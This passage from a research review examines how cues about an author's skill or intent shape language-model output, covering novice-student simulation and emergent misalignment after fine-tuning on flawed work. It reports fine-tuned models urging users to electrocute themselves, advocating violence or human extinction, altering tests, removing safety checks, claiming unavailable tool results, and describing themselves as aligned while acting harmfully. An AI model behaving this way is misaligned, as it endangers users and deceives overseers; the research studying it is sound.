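Addresses made much less difference when the prompt also contained five worked examples. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and these raised the model's average only from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. For a model trained on the same documents without addresses, the average went from 55.7 to 55.8. This fits the mixture formula, in which an address should matter less once correct examples have shown what kind of text this is. But the addresses and the set of tests also differed from those in the table, so the comparison is only suggestive.

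A model trained with addresses also matched one trained in the ordinary way on 50 per cent more data. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit didn't depend on the site's name, only on marking which documents came from the same place. The model could still learn to associate a random string with reliability if the documents that followed it were accurate.

Source labels can also affect something closer to character. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's web address in front of freely generated text, the text became less toxic, even from the model trained without addresses. But they used other addresses when they measured accuracy, so they haven't shown that a single label changes both skill and character.

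### Prompts written by beginners

People also reveal their skill in how they write a request. Beginning programmers often struggle to get working code from language models, perhaps because their unskilled wording leads the model to write less skilled code, or because they leave out information the model needs.

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students who had taken one programming course. For each of eight small problems, students saw example inputs and outputs and described in words what the program should do. A model wrote the code, a website tested it, and the student could then revise the description. The description was inserted as the comment at the top of the function. A programmer normally writes that comment along with the code, so a beginner's wording was a cue about who wrote the code, at least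 for a model that simply continues files.

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 of these prompts, from 80 students, in *Substance Beats Style*. To test the effect of wording, they swapped technical terms for others that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and had two Llama 3.1 models write code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing beginners' terms with standard ones didn't reliably help. Some swaps in the other direction lowered success, such as replacing "list" with "set" or "return" with "print". But these swaps changed the task as well as how skilled the prompt sounded, because in Python a set is a different type of data from a list, and printing a value isn't the same as returning it.

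To test the effect of missing information, experienced teachers listed the facts that a description of each problem should include. In one problem, the program had to add up a shopping bill, and many students forgot to say that the total should be rounded to two decimal places. Students' last prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time when they contained every fact on the list, and 40 per cent of the time when at least one was missing. This gap is somewhat inflated because the teachers drew up the lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained.

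Most of the complete descriptions therefore worked, even though beginners wrote them. Missing information seems to be the main problem, and any harm from unskilled wording is probably modest. Lucchetti and colleagues can't rule out a modest effect, because they changed the terms for one concept at a time and left the rest of the prompt in a beginner's words.

In *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks*, Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues (2025) reworded the whole problem description. They had three models rewrite 164 programming problems, once in advanced English and once in simple English, then try to solve both versions. The table gives the percentage of solutions that passed the tests.

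| Model | Advanced English | Simple English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.9 | 91.5 |

All three models did worse with simple English. Gemini solved 26 fewer problems. GPT-4o solved five fewer and Claude four fewer, which could easily be chance.

However, simplifying a description can also remove information. In a sample prompt, "returns 'True'" became "says 'True'", similar to the change from "return" to "print" that lowered success in Lucchetti and colleagues' study. Gemini simplified the most. By the researchers' vocabulary measure, 24 of its simple descriptions fell below upper-intermediate English, compared with nine of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's. Gemini's large drop in performance may therefore be due to lost detail. Isolating the effect of style would require checking that both versions of each problem specify the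 same program.

Simple English also led GPT-4o to write simpler code. The number of its solutions that used only beginner-level features of Python rose from 16 to 40. Simple code can still be correct, and a skilled programmer might well choose it for a reader who seems to be a beginner.

### Cues about the reader

When a model gives worse answers to users who seem less educated, it may be adjusting to its reader rather than simulating a less skilled author, just as a good teacher answers a child and a colleague differently without becoming less able.

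Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe an early experiment, from 2022, in which Perez and colleagues introduced users as either "very educated" or "very uneducated" and measured how often models endorsed misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Perez and colleagues didn't report how the models did with no description of the user, so we can't tell whether the models did worse for uneducated users or better for educated ones.

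Poole-Dayan and colleagues included a baseline with no user biography. Claude 3 Opus did worse on science questions for less educated users, and on TruthfulQA all three models tested (Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B) gave significantly fewer truthful answers to less educated users than with no biography. They suggest that post-training may be partly responsible. People who know little about a topic may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model can learn to tell less educated users what they expect to hear. Such a model would be adjusting to its reader, without necessarily changing its estimate of the author's skill.

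This explanation fits TruthfulQA, which is about popular misconceptions, better than ordinary science questions. A user's lack of education is a reason to explain more simply, but not to choose the wrong option. Some of Claude's refusals explicitly mentioned the user. In one, Claude said the terminology seemed too far from the user's life in a small village and that it didn't want to mislead them.

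Other refusals looked more like imitation. Claude sometimes replied in broken English or a mock rural dialect, as if the biography described the character it should play. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1 per cent for highly educated users. In the replies that imitated the user, a cue about the user seems to have worked partly as a cue about the author. But Claude didn't choose an option in these replies, so they don't show that it also imitated the user's mistakes.

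An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using the same biography once for the person asking and once for the person answering. Accuracy should fall mainly in the first case if the model is adjusting to its reader, and mainly in the second if it is following an estimate of the author's skill. Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 162 roles and found that accuracy was slightly higher when the role described the reader than when it described the model. But most of their roles had little to do with education, so we can't tell from this average how models respond to an author or reader who seems unskilled.

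## Asking a model to perform as a novice

If an assistant's estimate of the author's skill controls its performance, a prompt that describes the author as a child or a beginner should lower its scores and lead to the kinds of mistakes that children or beginners make. Education researchers have run many such tests, because teachers could practise on simulated pupils and exam writers could try out questions on them.

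### Simulated children

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation included a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one of the two tasks, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children aged about four and older say the cupboard.

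Older simulated children generally gave longer answers and were right more often, so Milička and colleagues concluded that models can play down their abilities. GPT-3.5-turbo followed this pattern on the Maxi task, but GPT-4 was usually right even when it played a one-year-old. One reply in that role was "Cup-cup! Choco!", baby talk for the correct answer.

The prompts conveyed the child's age in three ways. Some stated it. Others first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children's understanding develops. The rest didn't mention the age but opened with about 100 lines of a real conversation with a child that old. These transcripts matter most for the author account, because they probably contained no false-belief task from which a model could copy a wrong answer. They worked well with GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that signs of immaturity in a child's speech lowered the model's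 performance on a reasoning task. With GPT-4, however, the answers were too accurate for a child of that age.

Both tasks are famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of how children of each age respond to them. Even so, the models didn't always apply this knowledge correctly. In one conversation that began with the expert's explanation, a simulated two-year-old gave the right answer, "Cupboard!" The model then added a note explaining the answer as a mistake, on the grounds that so young a child doesn't understand false beliefs and would therefore name the cupboard.

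### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of getting a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. A pupil who has never learned to borrow in subtraction has only wrong or incomplete methods to use. A model playing that pupil also has the correct method, which can influence its working even when its final answer is wrong. Its errors then tend to look like an expert's solution with a slip added.

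Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so gets 45 for 52 − 17 (the answer is 35) and 55 for 81 − 36 (the answer is 45). Yuan and colleagues would require a model that simulates this pupil to make the same error wherever it applies, and to give explanations that reflect the same misunderstanding throughout a conversation. The model should also perform at the pupil's level on everything else, so it should get 58 − 23 right.

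Yuan and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't rule out that a knowledgeable model could simulate a novice well. Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as input, still represented threats when it made the blunders of a low-rated player. A good teacher can predict a pupil's wrong answer while knowing the right one. A knowledgeable model has difficulty simulating a novice only if its knowledge of the subject affects its output more than its knowledge of how novices behave.

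### Fifth-graders who rarely make mistakes

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian children in grades four to six gave to reading questions. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old would, adding that the student might not always be right. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one real pupil.

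The real pupils in this comparison averaged 68.7 per cent. The table compares their results with those of the models, random guessing and a second group of real pupils. The third column measures how much the distribution of individual scores differed from that of the first group of pupils, with 0 meaning no difference. The last column shows how well the difficulty of the questions correlated with their difficulty for that first group.

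| Who answered | Average score (%) | Difference in distribution | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of real pupils | 66.1 | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 37.8 | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6 | 0.634 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 0.646 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 0.679 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2 | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 0.732 | 0.26 |
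| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5 | 0.773 | 0.25 |

With the description, Mixtral scored 4.4 points below a perfect score, so the description lowered its score by at most that much. The real children scored 31 points below a perfect score.

Random guessing matched the children's distribution of scores better than any model did, because the guessers' scores varied while the models' scores clustered near the top. This was partly because every simulated pupil had the same description, so they had little reason to vary like a real class. Random guessing also better matched which questions the children found difficult, probably because questions that allow several ticked boxes are hard for both children and random guessers.

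The word "typical" might also have raised the models' scores. If 69 per cent of children choose the right option, a model that always gives the most typical answer will be right every time. But Balog and Bakken sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which only partly favours the most likely option. On a question with two options, a model whose probabilities matched the children's choices would have scored about 76 per cent at that temperature, rather than 69. The models must have given the right answers much more probability than the share of children who chose them.

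The more capable models resembled the children less, which shows that greater capability didn't make them follow the description any better. The result doesn't show that capability makes a model worse at simulating a child. If a model largely ignores the description, its score reflects its own reading ability, and a better reader will be further from the children's average.

### Matching the score and matching the errors

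Lowering a model's average to a child's level is easy, but the model may still make different mistakes from a child. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a simulated error to be the kind a real student would make.

Balog and Bakken showed the difference by randomly changing a model's correct answers to wrong ones until its average score matched the children's. The correlation of difficulty was then close to zero, because the changes affected easy questions as often as hard ones. They also told two models to act like a below-average student. The instruction had little effect on one, and the other followed it but still didn't match the children's distribution of scores.

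Limiting what the models could read worked better. In one version, a model picks out up to four facts from the text and answers the questions using only those facts. This brought Llama-3.3-70B's average to within 3.7 points of the children's and reduced the difference in distribution from 0.679 to 0.093, but the correlation of difficulty rose only from 0.24 to 0.30. In another version, the model picks up to two facts for each question separately. The correlation then reached 0.46, but the average was still 24 points too high. Both versions work by withholding information, so they don't show that a model can lower its own competence to fit an author.

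Mathematics questions gave better results. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (*Take Out Your Calculators*, 2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from a national test in the United States. They filled each simulated class with pupils at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", and described what pupils at each level can do. With the best models, the share of simulated pupils who answered a question correctly correlated with the real share at 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth.

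These correlations measure whether the simulated pupils had trouble with the same questions as real pupils. A simulated class that scored 20 points too high on every question would still have a perfect correlation. The correlations also don't show whether the simulated pupils chose the same wrong options as real pupils, because they depend only on whether each answer was right.

Acquaye and colleagues found that models with weaker mathematics tended to predict question difficulty better. A weak model gets hard questions wrong whatever role it is given, so its own limits may produce some of the realistic pattern. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B had similar accuracy when they answered without a role (81 and 83 per cent) but eighth-grade correlations of 0.44 and 0.72.

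### Keeping a misconception during a lesson

A simulated pupil for teacher training has to keep a misconception through a whole conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. The researchers call it competence leakage when a pupil shows more knowledge or self-awareness than its profile allows.

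In the subtraction lessons, 66.9 per cent of departures from the profile showed knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had, compared with 55.4 per cent in science and 36.5 per cent in first-grade addition. In another 8 to 12 per cent of departures, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the lesson when it shouldn't have. Xu and colleagues selected only conversations with at least one departure, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles.

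They then retested remarks by teachers that had led to leakage. GPT-5.3-chat departed from the profile 61.7 per cent of the time when it received a remark about subtraction on its own, and 70 to 90 per cent of the time when it also had the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers supplied it. In science, the rate rose from 21.6 per cent to between 33.3 and 47.1 per cent.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models simulating students abandoned their assigned misconception at any sign of correction and worked out the answer from what they knew. A real student with that misconception would often need an explanation that addressed it before giving it up.

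More capable models leaked less in Xu and colleagues' tests, which seems to conflict with Balog and Bakken's result. The difference may come from the prompts. Xu and colleagues' profiles stated exactly what the pupil did and didn't know, which gave an advantage to models that follow instructions well. Balog and Bakken gave only a general description and left the model to work out what a child would miss. However, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more during conversations when using high reasoning effort than when using none.

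Detailed prompts can make a model fail at some skills and keep others. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of mathematical skills that a student had or lacked. Some prompts told the model to make consistent mistakes on the missing skills, some showed examples of right and wrong answers, and some did both. Only the prompts that did both worked well. On an error measure where 0 means a perfect match with the list, they scored 0.08 for fourth-grade questions and 0.12 for fifth-grade ones, while instructions or examples alone scored between 0.46 and 0.59.

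Claude followed the lists most closely, but its scores don't look like those of someone who lacks a skill. On fourth-grade questions, its accuracy on the missing skills was 7.6 per cent of its normal accuracy, while guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent accuracy. Real pupils can also score below chance if a wrong option matches their misconception. But Apartsin and colleagues asked for mistakes without specifying a misconception, so Claude was probably working out the right answer and deliberately avoiding it.

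### Changing the weights

Further training might keep a model's knowledge out of its answers if a prompt can't. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried machine unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to favour plausible wrong answers to questions about Python. Its accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 75 per cent after training on the smallest set of questions, and to below 50 per cent after training on the largest sets. Training it again on the correct answers restored part of the lost accuracy.

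Song and colleagues claim that unlearning produces more novice-like responses than prompting does, but they list a comparison with prompting as future work. They didn't compare the model with real beginners either, so the experiment shows that the model scored lower, not that it makes the same errors as a beginner. The model may have learned to choose wrong options while keeping much of the knowledge it was supposed to unlearn.

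Training on real learners' work directly targets the pattern of errors. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the records of many learners in one subject. It then trained a separate copy on each of 60 individuals' work and tested how well the copy predicted that person's other work. The copies were compared with GPT-5.4, which received information about each learner in its prompt.

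| Measure of match with the real learner | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: predicted the player's move | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English writing: matched the learner's error profile | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Mathematics: predicted the student's chosen answer | 0.612 | 0.638 |

The trained simulators did better in all three subjects, though only slightly in mathematics, where there were 15 students. The large difference in chess may partly reflect GPT-5.4's weakness at chess rather than an inability to imitate weaker players. Maia-2, which learned from human games but knew only each player's rating, scored 0.454. Qwen's improvement in mathematics, from 0.492 before training to 0.638 afterwards, is clearer evidence that training helped.

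The trained simulators could still improve on a learner's mistake. After reading a tutor's advice about a bad chess move, they chose the recommended move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-5.4. This is only weak support for the prediction that better performance can still be recovered, because the training data included mistakes followed by advice and the corrected move.

### Whether post-training is the cause

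In current assistants, then, a sentence describing a novice can't freely lower competence. This could be because the model's estimate of the author's skill has little effect on its performance, or because the description didn't change that estimate. When an adult novelist writes dialogue for a child, the child's mistakes are the ones the adult thinks of. An assistant playing a pupil may likewise remain a skilled author writing a pupil's part. A probe for the author's skill, like the one Karvonen used in chess, could help tell these explanations apart by showing whether the estimate falls when the prompt describes a novice.

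Milička and colleagues suspect that post-training made GPT-4 too accurate, and they suggest that base models may give better simulations. This is plausible because post-training mostly rewards correct and helpful answers. But if Yuan and colleagues' argument about unknowing is right, a base model should also have trouble leaving out what it knows, because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training.

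Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it would help settle the question. Since a base model continues documents, the prompt could be a fifth-grader's test paper with several questions already answered, including some typical mistakes. Both models would continue the same paper, and the experimenter would compare their scores, missed questions and wrong choices with those of real pupils. The experimenter would also need each model's score when the answers already filled in are all correct, because the base model may be less accurate to begin with.

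If the base model made a fifth-grader's mistakes and the assistant didn't, post-training would be the likely cause. If both stayed nearly perfect, pre-training would be the more likely cause, either because the models can't ignore what they know or because they have seen too few children's tests to learn which mistakes are common. If both made a fifth-grader's mistakes, the weak results so far would be due mainly to prompts that describe a novice instead of showing a novice's work.

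## Fine-tuning on flawed work and the change in character

Telling an assistant to act like a beginner barely lowers its performance, but training it on a few thousand examples of bad work can change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover. Because a flaw can come from lack of skill or from bad intent, this kind of training tests the claim that skill and character are coupled. It can show whether evidence of poor work changes a model's character and whether it also changes the model's skill.

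### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

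The rate of harmful answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives it as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. An ideal predictor that treated all 6,000 programs as one person's work would assign almost all its probability to one type of author. Since most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless, either the author it inferred was of a type that is rarely openly malicious, or its estimate changed much less than the mixture formula would predict.

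In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same vulnerable code but had the user request it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. But that request makes both malice and ignorance less likely, so the control doesn't show which the model had inferred. A more informative control would present the same code as a beginner's honest attempt. If the author account is right, a model trained on that version should write worse code without becoming malicious.

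### Subtle and obvious mistakes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared obvious and subtle errors in training data. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

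One question came from someone who had nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer recommended saline spray, less heat and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommended more time in the sauna, so that the body would adapt. The subtly wrong answer attributed the nosebleeds to a spike in blood pressure and recommended a daily aspirin to thin the blood, which tends to make bleeding worse.

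Wang and colleagues tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, but training on correct answers didn't. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

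Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Explaining away predicts this direction, because an error made alongside technical detail is less likely to come from ignorance.

The difference is small, though, and the grading may account for it. Wang and colleagues discarded absurd or satirical answers and sampled new ones, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of the discarded kind. On a wider set of questions, the models trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend illegal acts, which doesn't fit the idea that subtle errors lead a model to infer malice more strongly.

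The obviously wrong answers also represent incompetence poorly. Wang and colleagues describe them as often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, and someone who writes that may well be joking. To test explaining away, an experimenter would need to keep the wrong advice the same and change only the signs of expertise around it.

### Mistakes that people really made

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write these wrong answers deliberately. They also trained GPT-4o on flawed work by people, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions.

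On one of the human datasets, GPT-4o became partly incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps, and the graders classed some of its rambling answers as misaligned. When Wang and colleagues considered only versions of the model that stayed mostly coherent, misalignment was below 1 per cent for every human dataset. Flawed human work caused only slightly more misalignment than good human work, and not consistently.

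This suggests that ordinary mistakes don't lead a model to infer malice. It fits the mixture formula, because most people who publish vulnerable code probably do so by accident. But the coherent versions may have had too little training for a change in character to appear. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly rewrite four of the human datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell, so both were probably due in part to the text being unlike GPT-4o's own.

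Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programs that passed their tests dishonestly, for example by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it more often claimed results from tools it couldn't use, removed safety checks and invented facts. This change in character roughly matches the author that the training examples suggest, since a programmer who cheats on tests is dishonest but not necessarily violent.

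### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the misaligned models. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. Theirs learned its 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text.

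Wang and colleagues measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on flawed work. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations. They call the feature that caused misalignment most strongly the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added it, GPT-4o answered like a comic villain, and when they subtracted it from misaligned models, misalignment fell. In their main comparison, its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

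The toxic persona feature gives some direct support to the Bayesian explanation. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made every set of wrong advice more probable and almost every set of correct advice less probable. The model therefore already associated bad advice with this kind of character, so training on bad advice could reduce its prediction errors by making the character more prominent.

The mixture formula also needs the corresponding figure for an unskilled character. If a "confused beginner" feature made the wrong advice even more likely, training should mainly have made the model less competent. Wang and colleagues were unlikely to find such a feature, because they selected features by how much misalignment each one caused. Several of the ten features they kept concern sarcasm, and none clearly represents a lack of skill.

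Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make its answers less factually accurate. This counts against the prediction that a change in character also changes skill. A sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors, but a sarcastic author says false things on purpose, so this isn't a loss of skill.

The change can also occur without flawed text to imitate. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for giving inaccurate answers. It became misaligned in several fields, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy". The reward was only a number, so the model had no flawed examples to copy. Copying is therefore a weaker explanation here than it was for flawed code in the prompt.

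### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Su and colleagues used this method to compare training on an evil character with training on incorrect advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, training on the evil character moved the activations much further along the "evil" direction than training on incorrect advice did, and examples that caused larger shifts were followed by more evil answers. These measurements are correlations, so they don't show that the shift caused the behaviour.

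Nadaf tested causation in the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same reply after each of two prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as careful and helpful. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf repeated this with different prompts in medicine, finance, sports and code, and reduced the differences in each field to a subspace spanned by four directions. The subspaces for the four fields overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

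Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Without intervention, 27.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent when removing a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent while nearly all answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

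These results are strong evidence that a representation of the writer can affect a model's character. They don't show that this representation is of skill, because Nadaf's prompts contrasted reckless and harmful writers with careful and helpful ones, and an incompetent but well-meaning writer fits neither description.

Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The score measured how misaligned the advice was, so it was almost certain to fall once every answer became aligned. Nadaf didn't test the model's general ability after this intervention, and acknowledges that removing the subspace may have removed the model's capacity to represent any character.

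The timing of the intervention also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues tried a different intervention, penalising movement along a trait's direction during training, but the model learned the trait along other directions.

### How much the apparent intent matters

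Nadaf also looked for the effect of intent at the start of training. Two datasets contained the same insecure code, but one presented it as educational material. For each dataset, Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones.

In 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions, the step on plain insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the step on educational code did. Nadaf calls this result intent-graded, because the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed. The result is consistent with the security-course control and with explaining away.

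The effect was small, however, at about 7 per cent of the shift that both datasets had in common. A first training step on ordinary, harmless conversation favoured misaligned answers even more than one on insecure code, so bad intent doesn't explain most of the shift. After full training runs, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned when the model was trained on plain insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when it was trained on educational code. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o's behaviour therefore didn't appear in this smaller model.

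The author account also predicts that flawed work in several fields is better evidence about its author than the same amount of flawed work in one field. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, 26.9 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single fields. This difference could be due to chance. With harmless data from four fields, the rate was 1.0 per cent, so variety alone didn't cause the misalignment.

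### Models that act harmfully but call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning gave a model a single malicious character, its description of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by training Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. They gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also asked it 350 other questions, ten times each. The table shows the share of these questions that received at least one harmful answer.

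| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Gave a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 96 to 100% | 87 to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The inverted models did shift somewhat in other tests of how they described themselves, scoring between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned. The original model scored 0.04.

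An inverted persona at first resembles a well-meaning person who is bad at the job, who would give harmful advice and sincerely claim good intentions. Such a person was the most probable author in the worked example once the flaws were taken into account, so the insecure-code model might have inferred incompetence rather than malice.

Another of Weckauff and colleagues' tests makes this less likely. They showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent when it was harmful. An adviser who didn't know that the advice was harmful would have no reason to pick it less often. The model could apparently tell harmful answers from harmless ones, at least when it compared two finished answers.

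The model may have been lying about itself, or fine-tuning may have changed its behaviour more than its self-description. Weckauff and colleagues' preliminary analysis supports the second explanation, because the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. If so, "character" covers traits that can change independently, and a test of one may not reveal a change in another.

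In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to the persona explanation more generally. They found that a fine-tuned model gave more evil answers when a question was closer to the training data in the original model's activation space. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were was −0.73. If the model had simply taken on an evil character, it should be evil on distant questions too.

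A model's estimate of the author could still depend on the question, since the model may treat a finance question as evidence that the reckless financial adviser is speaking. But Li and colleagues also report that no general misalignment direction transfers between models trained on different data. This conflicts with Nadaf's finding that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random controls). The studies used different methods, and the disagreement is unresolved.

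Models can also learn to produce flawed work without developing emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models tended to show more of it. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of performance on the trained task.

### Incompetent, malicious or both

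The available test scores suggest that most misaligned models changed in character without losing much ability. The broadest set comes from Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured ability as the average score on three tests of science, school mathematics and following instructions.

They also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on questions outside the field of the training data. They expressed the change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise in the misbehaviour rate from 20 to 60 per cent counts as half of the distance to 100 per cent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

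| Model | Change in ability (points) | Misbehaviour, share of possible increase (%) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 56.5 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 30.6 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 23.6 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 22.0 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 21.7 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 19.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 7.9 | −0.9 |
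| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Four models misbehaved considerably more while their ability changed by less than 2 points. Ministral lost the most ability and misbehaved the most, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and misbehaved no more than Gemma-3-12B, which lost none.

The models didn't keep all their skills, though, since most gave fewer coherent answers to open questions. Llama-3.3-70B also made more false or invented claims. Its hallucination score rose by 41 per cent of the possible increase, although its test scores barely fell. It may have been able to give better answers than it did, which would fit with it simulating a less reliable author. But the hallucination score doesn't show whether skill or honesty changed.

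These averages are also an imperfect test of the effects of training on flawed work, because some of the 13 datasets directly taught bad behaviour, such as sycophancy. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code alone produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But Domingues and colleagues found more discrimination after that training, so the eight questions missed part of the change.

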